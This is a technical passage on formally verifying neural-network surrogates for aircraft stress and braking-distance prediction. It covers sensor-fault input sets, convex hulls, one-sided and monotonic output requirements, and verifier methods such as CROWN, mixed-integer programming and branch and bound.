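| Fault | What the network receives | Input set for the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at the last value | An old reading | aᵢ to bᵢ, or xᵢ ± rᵢT if the true value changes by at most rᵢ per second and the fault is at most T seconds old |
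| Stuck at zero or full scale | 0 or bᵢ | That single value |
| Bias | xᵢ + β | xᵢ − B to xᵢ + B, where B is the largest bias |
| Drift | xᵢ + d·t after t seconds | xᵢ − DT to xᵢ + DT, where D is the fastest drift and T the longest time |
| Wrong scale | k·xᵢ | All values between k_min·xᵢ and k_max·xᵢ |
| Spike | Any value, for one time step | aᵢ to bᵢ at that step, and the correct readings at the others |
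| Several sensors lost to one cause | Related errors on a group of channels | One shared unknown if the errors agree, or a separate range for each channel if they do not |

The limits B, D, T and k have to come from an analysis of how the sensor fails. Like the output tolerance, they are engineering judgements that the verifier does not check.

If a sensor is stuck at zero and every other reading is exact, the input set is a single point, and running the network once is enough to check it. A verifier is needed when the faulty value is unknown or when the healthy readings can also vary.

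Faults that last for several time steps need a more careful description. In an RUL estimator, for example, a bias adds the same error to the reading at every step. If a network takes 40 steps, a box gives the fault 40 independent errors, although there is only one unknown number, β. The accurate set is

x′ = x + βv, with −B ≤ β ≤ B,

where v has a 1 for each affected input and a 0 for every other input. For a drift, v has 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on at successive steps, and the unknown is the drift per step. An engineer can put a layer that calculates x + βv in front of the network, so that β becomes the only input. The verifier then searches a line segment instead of a 40-dimensional box.

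With several unknowns, the set becomes x + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …, a shape called a zonotope. Some verifiers accept such shapes directly. *NNV* (2020) describes one that works with zonotopes, polyhedra (sets bounded by flat faces) and related shapes.

### Why a 5 per cent box misses these faults

A box that allows 5 per cent either side of each reading corresponds to one row of the table. It describes a scale error of up to 5 per cent on each channel, and the error can differ between channels. This is a suitable model of imperfect calibration but not of sensor failure.

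If the correct reading is 400, a box of plus or minus 5 per cent runs from 380 to 420. A dead sensor reports 0, which is a change of 100 per cent. Collins's published benchmark uses perturbations of 5 to 40 per cent, but even 40 per cent of the reading would extend the box down only to 240. A percentage box has no width when the correct reading is zero, so it also excludes a sensor that jumps from zero to full scale.

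Raising the margin to 100 per cent would bring zero into the box, but on every channel at once. The input set would then include the case in which all 216 sensors are dead, from which no network can predict a stress. The property would fail at nearly every test point, and the failures would not show whether the network could still predict the stress with one dead sensor.

Normalisation can make the gap larger. For the earlier load with an average of 900 and a standard deviation of 100, the normalised box around a reading of 1,000 runs from 0.95 to 1.05, while a failed sensor's reading of zero becomes −9. If the software replaces a missing reading with the average, the network instead receives 0, an ordinary value. The input set therefore depends on how the software between the sensor and the network handles a lost signal.

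### Counting the combinations

An engineer can allow for sensor failures by freeing a few channels at a time instead of all of them. A freed channel may take any value between aᵢ and bᵢ, so it covers every fault in the table as well as faults that nobody has thought of. The engineer rarely knows in advance which sensors will fail, so this approach requires many queries.

Suppose that each of the 216 loads has its own sensor and that any two may fail together. The number of pairs is

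216 × 215 / 2 = 23,220.

These pairs also cover single failures, because a freed channel may still hold its correct value. If three sensors may fail, there are 1,656,360 combinations. These counts are for a single test point, so checking two failures at 1,000 test points would take 23 million queries, or about nine months at one second each.

A solver that accepts yes/no variables can deal with all the pairs in one query. Each channel gets a variable zᵢ, which is 1 if the sensor has failed and 0 if it has not:

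- xᵢ − zᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ) ≤ xᵢ′ ≤ xᵢ + zᵢ(bᵢ − xᵢ), for every channel i
- z₁ + z₂ + … + z₂₁₆ ≤ 2

The channel is free to vary when zᵢ is 1 and fixed when zᵢ is 0, because both limits then equal xᵢ. The solver still has to rule out every pair, but it may be able to rule out many of them together.

Knowledge of the aircraft can shorten the list much further. Most pairs of sensors share no probe, power supply or wiring, so they would fail together only by coincidence. Sensors that do share one of these may fail in groups of three or more, which a list of pairs would miss. If the safety analysis identified 30 groups with a common cause, each test point would need 30 queries for those groups and 216 for single failures. NADIR's attention to common causes also supports grouping sensors this way, because a list of all pairs gives no priority to the sensors most likely to fail together.

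### Abnormal loads are a different problem

A hard landing or severe turbulence changes the loads and therefore the true stress, though the sensors may still be working correctly. VALU3S's *Evaluation Scenarios*, a list from a European verification project, similarly has separate entries for sensor faults and low-probability hazardous events in an aircraft engine controller.

NADIR also includes both kinds of case. A fault detector must not raise an alarm when the weather is bad but the sensors are healthy, and Goupil calls this absence of false alarms "robustness". The fault-free tests include flight close to the stall, large sideslip and ten seconds with the stick fully back. In one wind-shear case, the wind reaches 90 knots in 190 seconds. Airbus also reconstructed the wind from four events in service, including 90 seconds of severe turbulence in a descent and a passage through cloud whose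 up- and downdraughts injured cabin crew. Goupil accepts that the list cannot be exhaustive, because there are too many combinations of aircraft configuration, flight condition and manoeuvre.

In all such events, many inputs change together, in proportions set by physics. A box does not preserve those proportions because it lets each input vary independently. For example, the two opposed loads used earlier contribute 100 and −80 to a stress of 20. Suppose a gust can increase them by up to 40 per cent. If they grow together, the stress rises to at most 28, but the box also lets them grow separately, which widens the range to between −12 and 60. Only stresses from 20 to 28 are physically possible, so a counterexample at 60 would correspond to an impossible gust.

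The problem gets worse with more inputs. When 216 loads rise together by a common factor, the possible inputs form a line. In the smallest box around that line, all but two corners have some loads at their maximum and others unchanged.

A proof for the whole box is still valid, because the box contains every real gust. However, the property may fail on the impossible combinations, and the engineer then learns nothing about the real ones.

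### Convex hulls

The ODD is usually represented as a box built from the range of each input in the training data. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu objects that such a box treats the inputs as independent, although sensor readings in aerospace are often strongly correlated. The box can therefore include combinations of inputs outside the real ODD, and a counterexample found there is irrelevant to certification. EASA's definition of the ODD supports this objection, since it lets the range of one parameter depend on the value of another.

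Liu, who works at Collins, proposes to use the convex hull of the data instead. This is the smallest convex set that contains all the data points, and in two dimensions it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. For data points p₁, …, p_N, the hull is the set of all their weighted averages:

H = { λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λ_N p_N : every λₖ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N = 1 }.

Suppose the data contain three pairs of loads: (0, 0), (100, 40) and (100, 60). Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give the point (50, 25), which is in the hull. The point (100, 0) is in the box but outside the hull, because no weights produce it. The hull is a triangle with an area of 1,000, and the box has an area of 6,000, so using the hull excludes five sixths of the box. With ten independent pairs of this kind, the hull would fill about one part in 60 million of the box's volume.

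All the conditions in the formula are linear, and Liu notes that leading verifiers natively support sets defined this way. An engineer can also treat the weights λₖ as the inputs and calculate x from them in an extra layer, as with the bias above. Liu has applied the method to industrial-scale networks.

A hull can still contain impossible points, because physical relationships may be curved. The pressure due to an aircraft's motion grows roughly with the square of its speed. If the pressure is 1 unit at 100 knots, it is 2.25 units at 150 knots and 4 units at 200 knots. The hull of the points at 100 and 200 knots contains 2.5 units at 150 knots, which cannot occur. This error is much smaller than the box's, which would allow 4 units at 100 knots.

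A more serious risk is that the hull is too small. It leaves out every combination of inputs more extreme than the data, and with 216 inputs even an ordinary new flight can easily fall outside the hull of a few thousand recorded points. A proof over the hull would not apply to that flight. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, read EASA's guidance as requiring proof that the ODD has no critical gaps, and a tight hull could leave many such gaps. A box built from observed ranges usually errs towards including too much, which can make a proof fail but does not invalidate one that succeeds.

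For abnormal loads, the choice of data matters more than the shape of the input set. A hull around routine flights excludes hard landings, so the data must include severe events. These will mostly come from simulation because few aircraft in service experience them. Engineers could also obtain some by running reconstructed winds, like those in NADIR, through a loads model.

### Freeing the failed channel

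The hull is the wrong description of the inputs when a sensor fails. It excludes unusual combinations because healthy readings are correlated, and a failure destroys that correlation. In the example above, the network receives the excluded point (100, 0) when the first load is 100 and the second sensor has failed and reads 0, so a proof over the triangle does not cover this case.

The remedy is to keep the hull for the healthy sensors and free the others. If S is the group of failed channels, the input set is

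X_S = { x′ : x′ⱼ = hⱼ for every j outside S, for some h in H, and aᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i in S }.

Here, h stands for the readings that the aircraft would have produced with every sensor working. The healthy channels report those readings, while the failed ones can report anything in their range. All the conditions are still linear, so a tool that can handle the hull can handle this set too. For a query around one test point, the engineer adds the condition that h stays close to that point.

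With only two inputs, letting one vary freely gives the whole box again, so using the hull doesn't shrink the set. With 216 inputs and two failed sensors, however, the hull still preserves the correlations among the other 214. The limits aᵢ and bᵢ must be the signal's rather than the training data's, because the training range may exclude the zero that a dead sensor outputs.

When several sensors fail for one reason, the right set depends on whether their errors agree. If they fail independently, the engineer frees each channel. If two blocked tubes report the same wrong pressure on channels i and k, an extra condition x′ᵢ = x′ₖ keeps the readings equal and makes the set smaller. If the network receives only the median of three sensors, there is just one channel to free. (Voting and run-time monitors can reduce how often a bad reading reaches the network, but they do not change how the network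 responds to one that does.)

A landing hard enough to overload the structure may also break a sensor. The same formula covers this combined case if H contains simulated hard landings and S contains the sensors that the impact could damage. Treating the load and the failure separately would miss it, because the hull of hard landings is built with every sensor working, and freeing a channel around a routine flight covers only ordinary loads.

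## What to require of the output when the input change is large

A stress network receives the same input whether the loads really change or faulty sensors report that change, as the earlier example of opposed loads showed. The difference matters more as the change grows. Suppose two loads contribute 25 and 15 to the stress in a part, for a total of 40, and a hard landing raises the contributions to 40 and 24. The correct prediction is then 64. If the loads stay the same and faulty sensors report the hard-landing values, the correct prediction is still 40. The bow tie's tolerance of 2 is right for the fault, but it would rule out the correct prediction for the landing.

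If the readings move from x to x′ and s is the true stress, any single prediction is wrong by at least half of |s(x′) − s(x)| in at least one of the two cases. Here a prediction of 52 minimizes the larger of the two errors, because it is 12 too high for the fault and 12 too low for the landing.

The conflict is unavoidable only when the false readings form a plausible set of loads. One dead sensor among 216 usually gives a reading that is inconsistent with the others. When it does, a network could in principle discount that reading, and it would be reasonable to require a tight tolerance. But training on healthy data does not reward this behavior.

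### Four alternatives

In the formulas below, s is the reference model and, as before, h stands for the readings the aircraft would have produced with every sensor working.

- Output range: l ≤ f(x′) ≤ u for every x′ in X.
- Proportional deviation: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ k₁|x₁′ − x₁| + k₂|x₂′ − x₂| + …, with one rate kᵢ per input.
- Partial monotonicity: if x′ is at least as large as x on a chosen group of inputs and equal to x on all the others, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).
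- One-sided bound: f(x′) ≥ s(h), so the prediction is never below the reference value for the true conditions.

The direction of the one-sided bound depends on which error is dangerous.

| Prediction | Unsafe error | One-sided bound | A monotonic requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Too low | f(x′) ≥ s(h) | More of a load that adds to the stress never lowers the prediction |
| Remaining useful life | Too long | f(x′) ≤ s(h) | More wear never lengthens the predicted life |
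| Braking distance | Too short | f(x′) ≥ s(h) | A higher landing speed never shortens the predicted distance |

### One dead sensor and one hard landing

In this example, the part again has a stress of 40 in normal flight, and the network predicts it correctly. In one test, the first sensor fails and reads 0 while the loads stay normal. In the other, all sensors work and the aircraft lands hard. The requirements permit the following predictions.

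| Requirement | First sensor reads 0 (true stress 40) | Hard landing (true stress 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Bow tie | 38 to 42 | 38 to 42 |
| Output range of 0 to 80 | 0 to 80 | 0 to 80 |
| Proportional, with each kᵢ equal to 1 | 15 to 65 | 16 to 64 |
| Monotonic in both loads | 40 or less | 40 or more |
| One-sided | 40 or more | 64 or more |

A network that adds up the contributions predicts 15 with the dead sensor and 64 in the hard landing. The 15 is dangerously low but satisfies the range, proportional and monotonic requirements. It violates the bow tie requirement, but so does the correct 64. Only the one-sided bound excludes the 15 and allows the 64.

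The one-sided bound can do this because it permits overestimates. In the earlier case, where the fault imitates the hard landing, a prediction of 64 satisfies the bound whichever one actually occurred. However, a network that always predicts 1,000 also satisfies it, so a second requirement is needed, such as a limit on the average overestimate.

The one-sided bound and monotonicity together also make predictions too conservative when a sensor can fail low. Suppose the first load can contribute up to 60 while the second contributes 15. When the first sensor reads 0, the true stress could be as high as 75, so the network must predict at least 75. Monotonicity then forces it to predict at least 75 for every other reading of that sensor, so the sensor is no longer useful. The healthy sensors can lower the required prediction. If a second load of 15 implies that the first is between 20 and 30,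 the true stress is between 35 and 45, and a prediction of 45 is enough.

### Ranges and rates

An output range is the easiest of these to verify because its bounds, l and u, are constants. If an engineer takes them from the part's physical limits, the range rules out little besides absurd predictions, such as a stress of 300.

A narrower output range is useful when the correct answer is known. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider et al., 2020) studies a small network that estimates how much fuel enters a vehicle's engine. The paper treats every disturbance as a false reading, so the correct amount y stays fixed. If a verifier proves that the output lies between l and u, the error is at most the larger of |l − y| and |u − y|.

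The disturbances were at most 1 per cent on one sensor and 0.1 per cent on the other. Random errors of this size raised the network's mean relative error from 6.6 to 8.8 per cent, and errors chosen by a gradient search raised it to 43.9 per cent. Training the network to keep its output range narrow cut the proved worst case to 16.5 per cent, but the error on undisturbed readings rose to 10.8 per cent. The network lost this accuracy in becoming more resistant to disturbances far smaller than a dead sensor would cause.

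Wong and colleagues recovered much of that accuracy by requiring robustness only for large fuel quantities, where errors matter most. In that range the network's error was about 3 per cent, with a proved worst case of 10.7 per cent. A stress network might benefit from the same approach, since high stresses cause most fatigue damage.

For a proportional requirement, the rates kᵢ can come from the structural model, as the stress added per unit of load. The requirement resembles a Lipschitz bound, but each input has its own rate, and the rates can differ between test points. Since |z| equals max(z, 0) + max(−z, 0), two extra ReLUs per input are enough to calculate the allowance. The allowance shrinks to zero as x′ approaches x, so the engineer should add a small constant to keep rounding errors from counting as violations.

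The proportional requirement ignores direction. In the hard landing, it allows the predicted stress to fall to 16 while the true stress rises to 64. Monotonicity rules out that fall but still allows a prediction of 41. Together, the two requirements limit the prediction to between 40 and 64.

Engineers can require monotonicity only if they know whether each load raises or lowers each stress. In the earlier example with contributions of 100 and −80, increasing the second load correctly lowers the stress. With 216 loads and 81 stresses there are 17,496 such effects, and some may change sign with the state of the structure. Partial monotonicity lets engineers state the requirement only for the load-stress pairs they are sure about.

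### Why monotonicity needs two runs

Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, explains that a single finite run of a program is enough to refute a safety property. An output range is one such property. Refuting monotonicity takes a pair of runs, each of which may look harmless on its own. Properties that relate several runs are called hyperproperties.

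*(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, which Caterina Urban of the French institute Inria presented at Airbus, describes a toy network that takes weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope as inputs and has four hidden layers of three neurons each. It compares the braking distance with a runway length of 2,500 and recommends either landing or going around. The safety property requires it to recommend landing for all inputs between −1 and 1.

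Urban uses abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with simpler descriptions that are guaranteed to contain them. Its simplest form computes an interval for each neuron. For her network, the intervals allow a braking distance of up to about 5,586, more than twice the length of the runway, so the analysis raises an alarm.

The alarm is false. Two neurons in the last hidden layer determine the distance, and the analysis adds their largest contributions, about 2,401 and 3,184. The published weights imply that these contributions are never both large, and that the distance stays below 2,500 for all permitted inputs. Urban's next step is to keep a formula for each neuron alongside its interval, which preserves some of the relationships between neurons.

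The network is safe in this sense but not monotonic. With the other five inputs at 0, raising the normalised speed from 0.30 to 0.31 lowers the calculated braking distance from about 94.5 to 87.4. Both distances fit easily on the runway, so checking each run separately would not reveal the fault. It can be found only by comparing the two runs.

### Verifying with two copies

A verifier can search for such pairs by putting two copies of the network into one query. Both copies have the same weights, but one receives x and the other x′. If M is the group of monotonic inputs, the verifier looks for values that satisfy

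- xᵢ ≤ xᵢ′ for every i in M
- xⱼ = xⱼ′ for every j outside M
- f(x) > f(x′).

If no such values exist, the network is monotonic in those inputs. The conditions on the inputs are linear, so the same solvers can handle them, but the query has twice as many neurons. For the Airbus stress network, it would have 660 hidden neurons instead of 330.

Calculating an output range for each copy separately does not work. Even for f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, both ranges run from 0 to 1, which does not rule out f(x) > f(x′). The verifier has to track how the copies relate. On a box-shaped domain, it can check the inputs in M one at a time, because any change from x to x′ can be split into a series of changes to single inputs.

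If x is a fixed test point, the proof needs only one copy of the network, because f(x) is a constant and f(x′) ≥ f(x) is just a lower bound on f(x′). The proof then covers only comparisons with that point. Local stability avoids the second copy in the same way.

Braking distance also depends on discrete inputs, such as whether a brake works. Ducoffe notes in her 2022 slides that earlier work on partial monotonicity relied on gradients, which work only for continuous inputs. Vidot's 2022 thesis, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, written with Airbus, handles discrete inputs with an exact optimisation solver. To measure how badly a network fails, it also calculates lower and upper bounds on the volume of the input space where monotonicity does not hold. A solver can produce such bounds by dividing the space into cells and checking whether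 the property fails anywhere in each cell and whether it holds anywhere in it. According to Ducoffe's slides, this kind of exact verification took less than ten hours on a laptop for the braking-distance network.

If a network is known to be monotonically increasing in all its inputs, its lowest output over a box of inputs is at the corner where every input is lowest, and its highest is at the opposite corner. Two runs of the network therefore give the exact output range, whether the box allows input changes of 5 or 100 per cent. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) applies a related idea during training.

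### Shifting the braking distance upward

A one-sided bound is harder to verify than monotonicity because it involves the reference model as well as the network. The reference model is often a large program that engineers can run but cannot give to a solver. Airbus therefore began with statistical methods for its braking-distance surrogate. The stakes are considerable because runway excursions during landing make up about a fifth of air transport accidents, according to *Abstract Interpretation-Based Certification of Hyperproperties for High-Stakes Machine Learning Software* (Urban, 2024).

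Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, call a surrogate safe at level 1 − ε if

P( f(X) ≥ s(X) ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where X is a landing drawn at random from a given distribution. Their method runs a trained network on a separate calibration set, finds its largest underestimate t, and adds t to every future prediction.

The Airbus study used 544,000 landings for training, 181,000 for calibration and 181,000 for the final test. Ducoffe compares three training methods. The first minimises the ordinary squared error, the second penalises underestimates more than overestimates, and the third adds an estimate of the coming shift to the training objective.

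| Training objective | Underestimates before the shift | Mean squared error before | Mean squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 55% | 5.3 | 142 |
| Asymmetric squared error | 53% | 5.7 | 112 |
| Squared error plus estimated shift | not given | not given | 94 |

(The slide gives 112 and 142 the same label, so the assignment of 142 to ordinary squared error is a likely reading, not a certain one.)

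Penalising underestimates barely reduced their number. The shift almost eliminated them, leaving no more than one in 181,000 test cases. The root-mean-square error rose from about 2.3 to between 9.7 and 11.9. Most of that increase comes from a handful of difficult landings, because the worst underestimate in the calibration set determines the shift for all the others. Including the shift in the training objective helps by discouraging such outliers.

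The guarantee, the 4 in 10,000 mentioned earlier, is weaker than the test result. The shift depends on the calibration data, so counting errors on those same data would not normally give a valid guarantee. Ducoffe and her co-authors therefore prove a bound that holds for all possible shifts at once, including one chosen after seeing the data.

A simpler argument gives a similar figure for this choice of shift. For any share ε, there is a level of underestimation that only that share of landings exceeds. The shift can fall below this level only if all n calibration landings did, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this probability to one in a billion, with n = 181,000, gives an ε of about 1.1 in 10,000. The published bound is looser because it also covers shifts that leave some errors in the calibration set.

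A margin can also grow with the prediction instead of being the same for every prediction. *Safety Assessment of Landing Performance Factors of Business Type of Aircraft* (van Es and van Eekeren, 2014) describes EASA limits that require operators of some aircraft to plan for a full stop within 60 per cent of the available landing distance, which amounts to multiplying the calculated distance by about 1.67.

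### Proving the overestimate

Gauffriau and colleagues replace the probability with a proof. Their assumption that the reference model is monotonic already bounds it within each small cell by s(b), its value at the upper corner b. They use a network that is also monotonic by design, with no negative weights, and train it until its output at the lower corner a is at least s(b). For every x in the cell,

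f(x) ≥ f(a) ≥ s(b) ≥ s(x).

If training succeeds for every cell, the network never underestimates anywhere in the domain.

Making the network provable greatly reduced its accuracy. On an industrial dataset, it had a typical error of 445.7, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary network without a guarantee. Another network without a proof, trained on distances with 300 added to each, still had a smaller error (302.6). The design also restricts the network's output to convex functions, because it uses ReLUs and no negative weights. Each extra knot must therefore add at least as much distance as the one before.

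A verifier can remove the restriction on the network by calculating a lower bound on f over the whole cell and comparing it with s(b). If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the cell further for the network alone, without rerunning the slow reference model. Ducoffe suggests using the results to reduce an overcautious margin. The assumption about the reference model remains, and no test of the network can confirm it.

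*Worst-case Nonlinear Regression* (2026) avoids that assumption for functions that are known explicitly. It trains a surrogate to minimise its largest error, uses global optimisation to find the input where the error is largest, adds that input to the training data, and repeats. If the final error is guaranteed to be at most E, adding E to every prediction ensures that the surrogate never underestimates the function. This method would suit a reference model written as equations better than the black box that Airbus had to work with.

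### Extending the bound to faulty readings

All these guarantees compare the network with the reference model on correct inputs. Monotonicity can extend them to large sensor errors. If a fault makes the readings x′ higher than the correct readings h on monotonic inputs, and leaves the others alone, then

f(x′) ≥ f(h) ≥ s(h).

As long as the network is monotonic over the whole range of the signal, the prediction is therefore still safe however large the error is, and the fault needs no separate verification. The statistical guarantee also still holds, because a fault of this kind can only raise a prediction.

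Readings that are too low remain dangerous. In a descent, the blocked Pitot tube described earlier makes airspeed read too low, because static pressure rises while the trapped pressure stays constant. A braking estimator that uses airspeed would then predict too short a stopping distance just before landing.

If the speed reading can be at most B too low, the system can add B to it before the network uses it. The corrected input is then never below the true speed, and the same inequalities apply. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so adding 10 knots to a reading of 140 lengthens the estimate by about 15 per cent. For a sensor that may read zero at any speed, B would have to be the highest possible speed, and the system would always predict the longest stop.

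## How a verifier decides, and why wide input sets are harder

Once an engineer has fixed an input set and an output requirement, a verifier has to find out whether any input in the set breaks the requirement. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the main methods:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- y = max(z₁, 0) − max(z₂, 0)

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, z₁ is 3, z₂ is 1 and y is 2. Suppose y must never fall below 1.1 and each input may change by up to 40 per cent, so that x₁ lies between 1.2 and 2.8 and x₂ between 0.6 and 1.4. The requirement holds on this box, where y ranges from 1.2 to 2.8, but the verifier still has to prove this.

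### Gradient attacks

A gradient attack adjusts a network's inputs, rather than the weights that training adjusts, to make the violation larger. It calculates how y responds to each input, moves the inputs in the direction that increases the violation, and moves any input that has left the set back to the edge. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Airbus uses, repeats this in small steps.

At the starting point both ReLUs pass on their inputs unchanged, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Changing x₁ has no effect there, and lowering x₂ lowers y twice as fast. The attack therefore lowers x₂ as far as it can, to 0.6, where y is 1.2. This input would have refuted a requirement of y ≥ 1.3. With a limit of 1.1, the attack does not show that the requirement holds, because y might be lower at an input it did not reach.

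Attacks can also get stuck. The function max(x − 1, 0) is flat at x = 0, so an attack that starts there never moves, even though the output rises to 1 at x = 2. Restarting from random points reduces this risk but does not remove it.

When a network has several outputs, the attack also needs a target. Ducoffe and colleagues try to raise or lower one predicted stress at a time, so a test point with 81 outputs can take up to 162 attacks.

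### Interval bounds

Interval bounds, the method behind the false alarm in Urban's braking example, work in the opposite direction, from the whole set towards the output. On the 40 per cent box:

- z₁ lies between 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 and 2.8 + 1.4 = 4.2.
- z₂ lies between 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 and 2.8 − 0.6 = 2.2, so max(z₂, 0) lies between 0 and 2.2.
- y lies between 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4 and 4.2 − 0 = 4.2.

A lower limit of −0.4 is far too low to prove the requirement, so the verifier returns "unknown". As in Urban's example, the calculation combines extremes that cannot occur together, because z₁ is lowest only when x₁ = 1.2 and z₂ is highest only when x₁ = 2.8.

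This error appears even with small changes. If each input moves by 5 per cent, interval bounds put y between 1.7 and 2.3, though it actually stays between 1.9 and 2.1. The method is attractive because it is fast, needing little more computation than a couple of ordinary predictions.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, a 2018 method that most leading verifiers now build on, bounds y between two linear functions of the inputs, whereas interval bounds keep only two numbers. When the inputs change by up to 5 per cent, z₁ and z₂ both stay positive, so the network reduces to y = 2x₂ and CROWN gives the exact range, 1.9 to 2.1.

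With 40 per cent changes, z₂ can be negative or positive. A ReLU whose input can have either sign within the set is ambiguous. (Most papers say "unstable".) No single linear formula describes an ambiguous ReLU, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval, −0.2 and 2.2, and the lower line here is z₂ itself:

z₂ ≤ max(z₂, 0) ≤ (11/12)(z₂ + 0.2).

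Because y subtracts this ReLU, the upper line gives the lower bound on y, and the lower line gives the upper bound:

- y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2) = (1/12)x₁ + (23/12)x₂ − 11/60
- y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂

On the box, the first expression is never below about 1.07 and the second is never above 2.8. The upper limit is exact and the lower one is close, but 1.07 is less than 1.1, so CROWN returns "unknown". It has not found a counterexample. The lower bound is smallest at x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = 0.6, where the network's actual output is 1.2, above 1.1.

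CROWN needs the interval from −0.2 to 2.2 before it can draw the lines. *Introducing DECOMON Verification for Neural Networks* (Ducoffe, 2025) describes two ways to get such intervals. One is a quick forward pass, and the other applies CROWN itself to the part of the network before each ReLU, which is slower but gives tighter intervals. The choice matters in deep networks because a loose interval in an early layer raises the upper line, which loosens the intervals in later layers and can make ReLUs look ambiguous when they are not.

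The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, since all of these stay below the ReLU. CROWN uses a slope of 1 here because the interval extends further above zero than below it. A slope of 0 would have raised the upper limit on y from 2.8 to 4.2. A refinement called α-CROWN tunes these slopes automatically, but it cannot prove the requirement in this case because the lower limit on y depends on the upper line, which is already as low as a straight line can be.

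### Mixed-integer programming

An optimisation solver can represent an ambiguous ReLU exactly if it has a yes/no variable for it. Let l and u be the lowest and highest values of the ReLU's input z, let r be its output, and let q be 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it outputs zero. The constraints, which Ducoffe calls the "big M" encoding in her 2024 slides, are:

- r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z
- r ≤ u·q
- r ≤ z − l(1 − q), with q equal to 0 or 1

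If q is 1, the last constraint becomes r ≤ z, which together with r ≥ z forces r = z. If q is 0, the third constraint forces r = 0, and r ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. A ReLU that is always active needs only the equation r = z.

For the worked network, the second ReLU has l = −0.2 and u = 2.2, and the first needs no yes/no variable. The engineer adds the input limits and the negation of the requirement, written as y ≤ 1.1. Solvers do not handle strict inequalities, so an output of exactly 1.1 also counts as a failure. No values satisfy all the constraints, so the requirement is proved. If the limit had been 1.3, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = 0.6. The method is complete, meaning that, given enough time, it either proves the requirement or finds a counterexample.

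The limits l and u affect the running time. Solvers usually begin by letting q take fractional values, which leaves only linear constraints and makes the problem easy to solve. With q = 1/3, the lowest possible y is 1.07, the same as CROWN's bound. If the engineer had supplied l = −10 and u = 10, which are also valid, the first bound would have been −3.5 and the solver would have needed more computation. In a larger network this happens at every ambiguous ReLU, so Ducoffe and colleagues calculate bounds on all the neurons first. If those bounds already settle the question, their program never calls the solver.

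The output must also have finite limits. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that these are guaranteed in general only if every input is bounded. A freed channel meets this condition because the sensor's reporting limits bound it.

### Branch and bound

After trying fractional values of q, the solver tries q = 0 and q = 1 separately. This method is called branch and bound, and verifiers can also use it without a general-purpose solver by computing the bounds with CROWN. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole input set and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It discards the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the others until it has proved them all or found a counterexample.

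In the worked network there is only one ambiguous ReLU to divide on:

- If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 1.2.
- If z₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.8.

Both values exceed 1.1, so one split proves what CROWN alone could not.

The verifier could instead have split the range of an input. Splitting x₂ at 1.0 leaves a lower half in which z₂ is always positive, so y is at least 1.2. In the upper half the ReLU is still ambiguous, but CROWN's bound rises to 1.84. Splitting either inputs or ReLUs can give a complete method for ReLU networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that the developers of the French verifier PyRAT split inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones.

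*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the best tools again combine linear bounds on graphics processors with branch and bound. Much recent work tries to reduce the number of parts that branch and bound has to check. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), does this by cutting away inputs for which the requirement is already proved. CROWN's lower bound on y is a formula in the inputs, so the verifier can use it to find them. In the worked network, the formula falls below 1.1 only in a small triangle near one corner, where x₁ is less than 1.6 and x₂ is less than about 0.617. If the verifier shrinks the box to fit this triangle, z₂ lies between about 0.58 and 1.0. The ReLU is then no longer ambiguous, y is 2x₂ again, and the proof is complete without any split.

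Splits also supply useful cuts. In the branch where z₂ ≤ 0, x₁ cannot exceed x₂, so both inputs must lie between 1.2 and 1.4, and the bound on y rises from 1.8 to 2.4. Zhou and colleagues report up to 96 per cent fewer subproblems on some benchmarks. Their faster variant shrinks only the input box and then reuses stored formulas. For one network with three hidden layers, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for recalculating all the bounds.

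### Exponential growth

If an input set leaves k ReLUs ambiguous, each can be on or off, which gives up to 2ᵏ combinations. *Learning to Split* (2025) calls each combination an activation pattern. The network is linear within one pattern, so checking a single pattern is easy, but there can be too many to check. If each check takes a thousandth of a second, checking all 2ᵏ patterns takes about a second for 10 ambiguous ReLUs, 12 days for 30 and more than 35,000 years for 50. The Airbus stress network has 330 ReLUs, which would give about 2 × 10⁹⁹ patterns if all of them were ambiguous.

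A verifier rarely has to check every activation pattern. No input produces many of them, and one good bound can eliminate the need to check millions of others. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) observes that a ReLU that is ambiguous on the whole input set may have a fixed state on part of it, so fixing one neuron's state can also fix others. But nothing guarantees that this will happen often enough.

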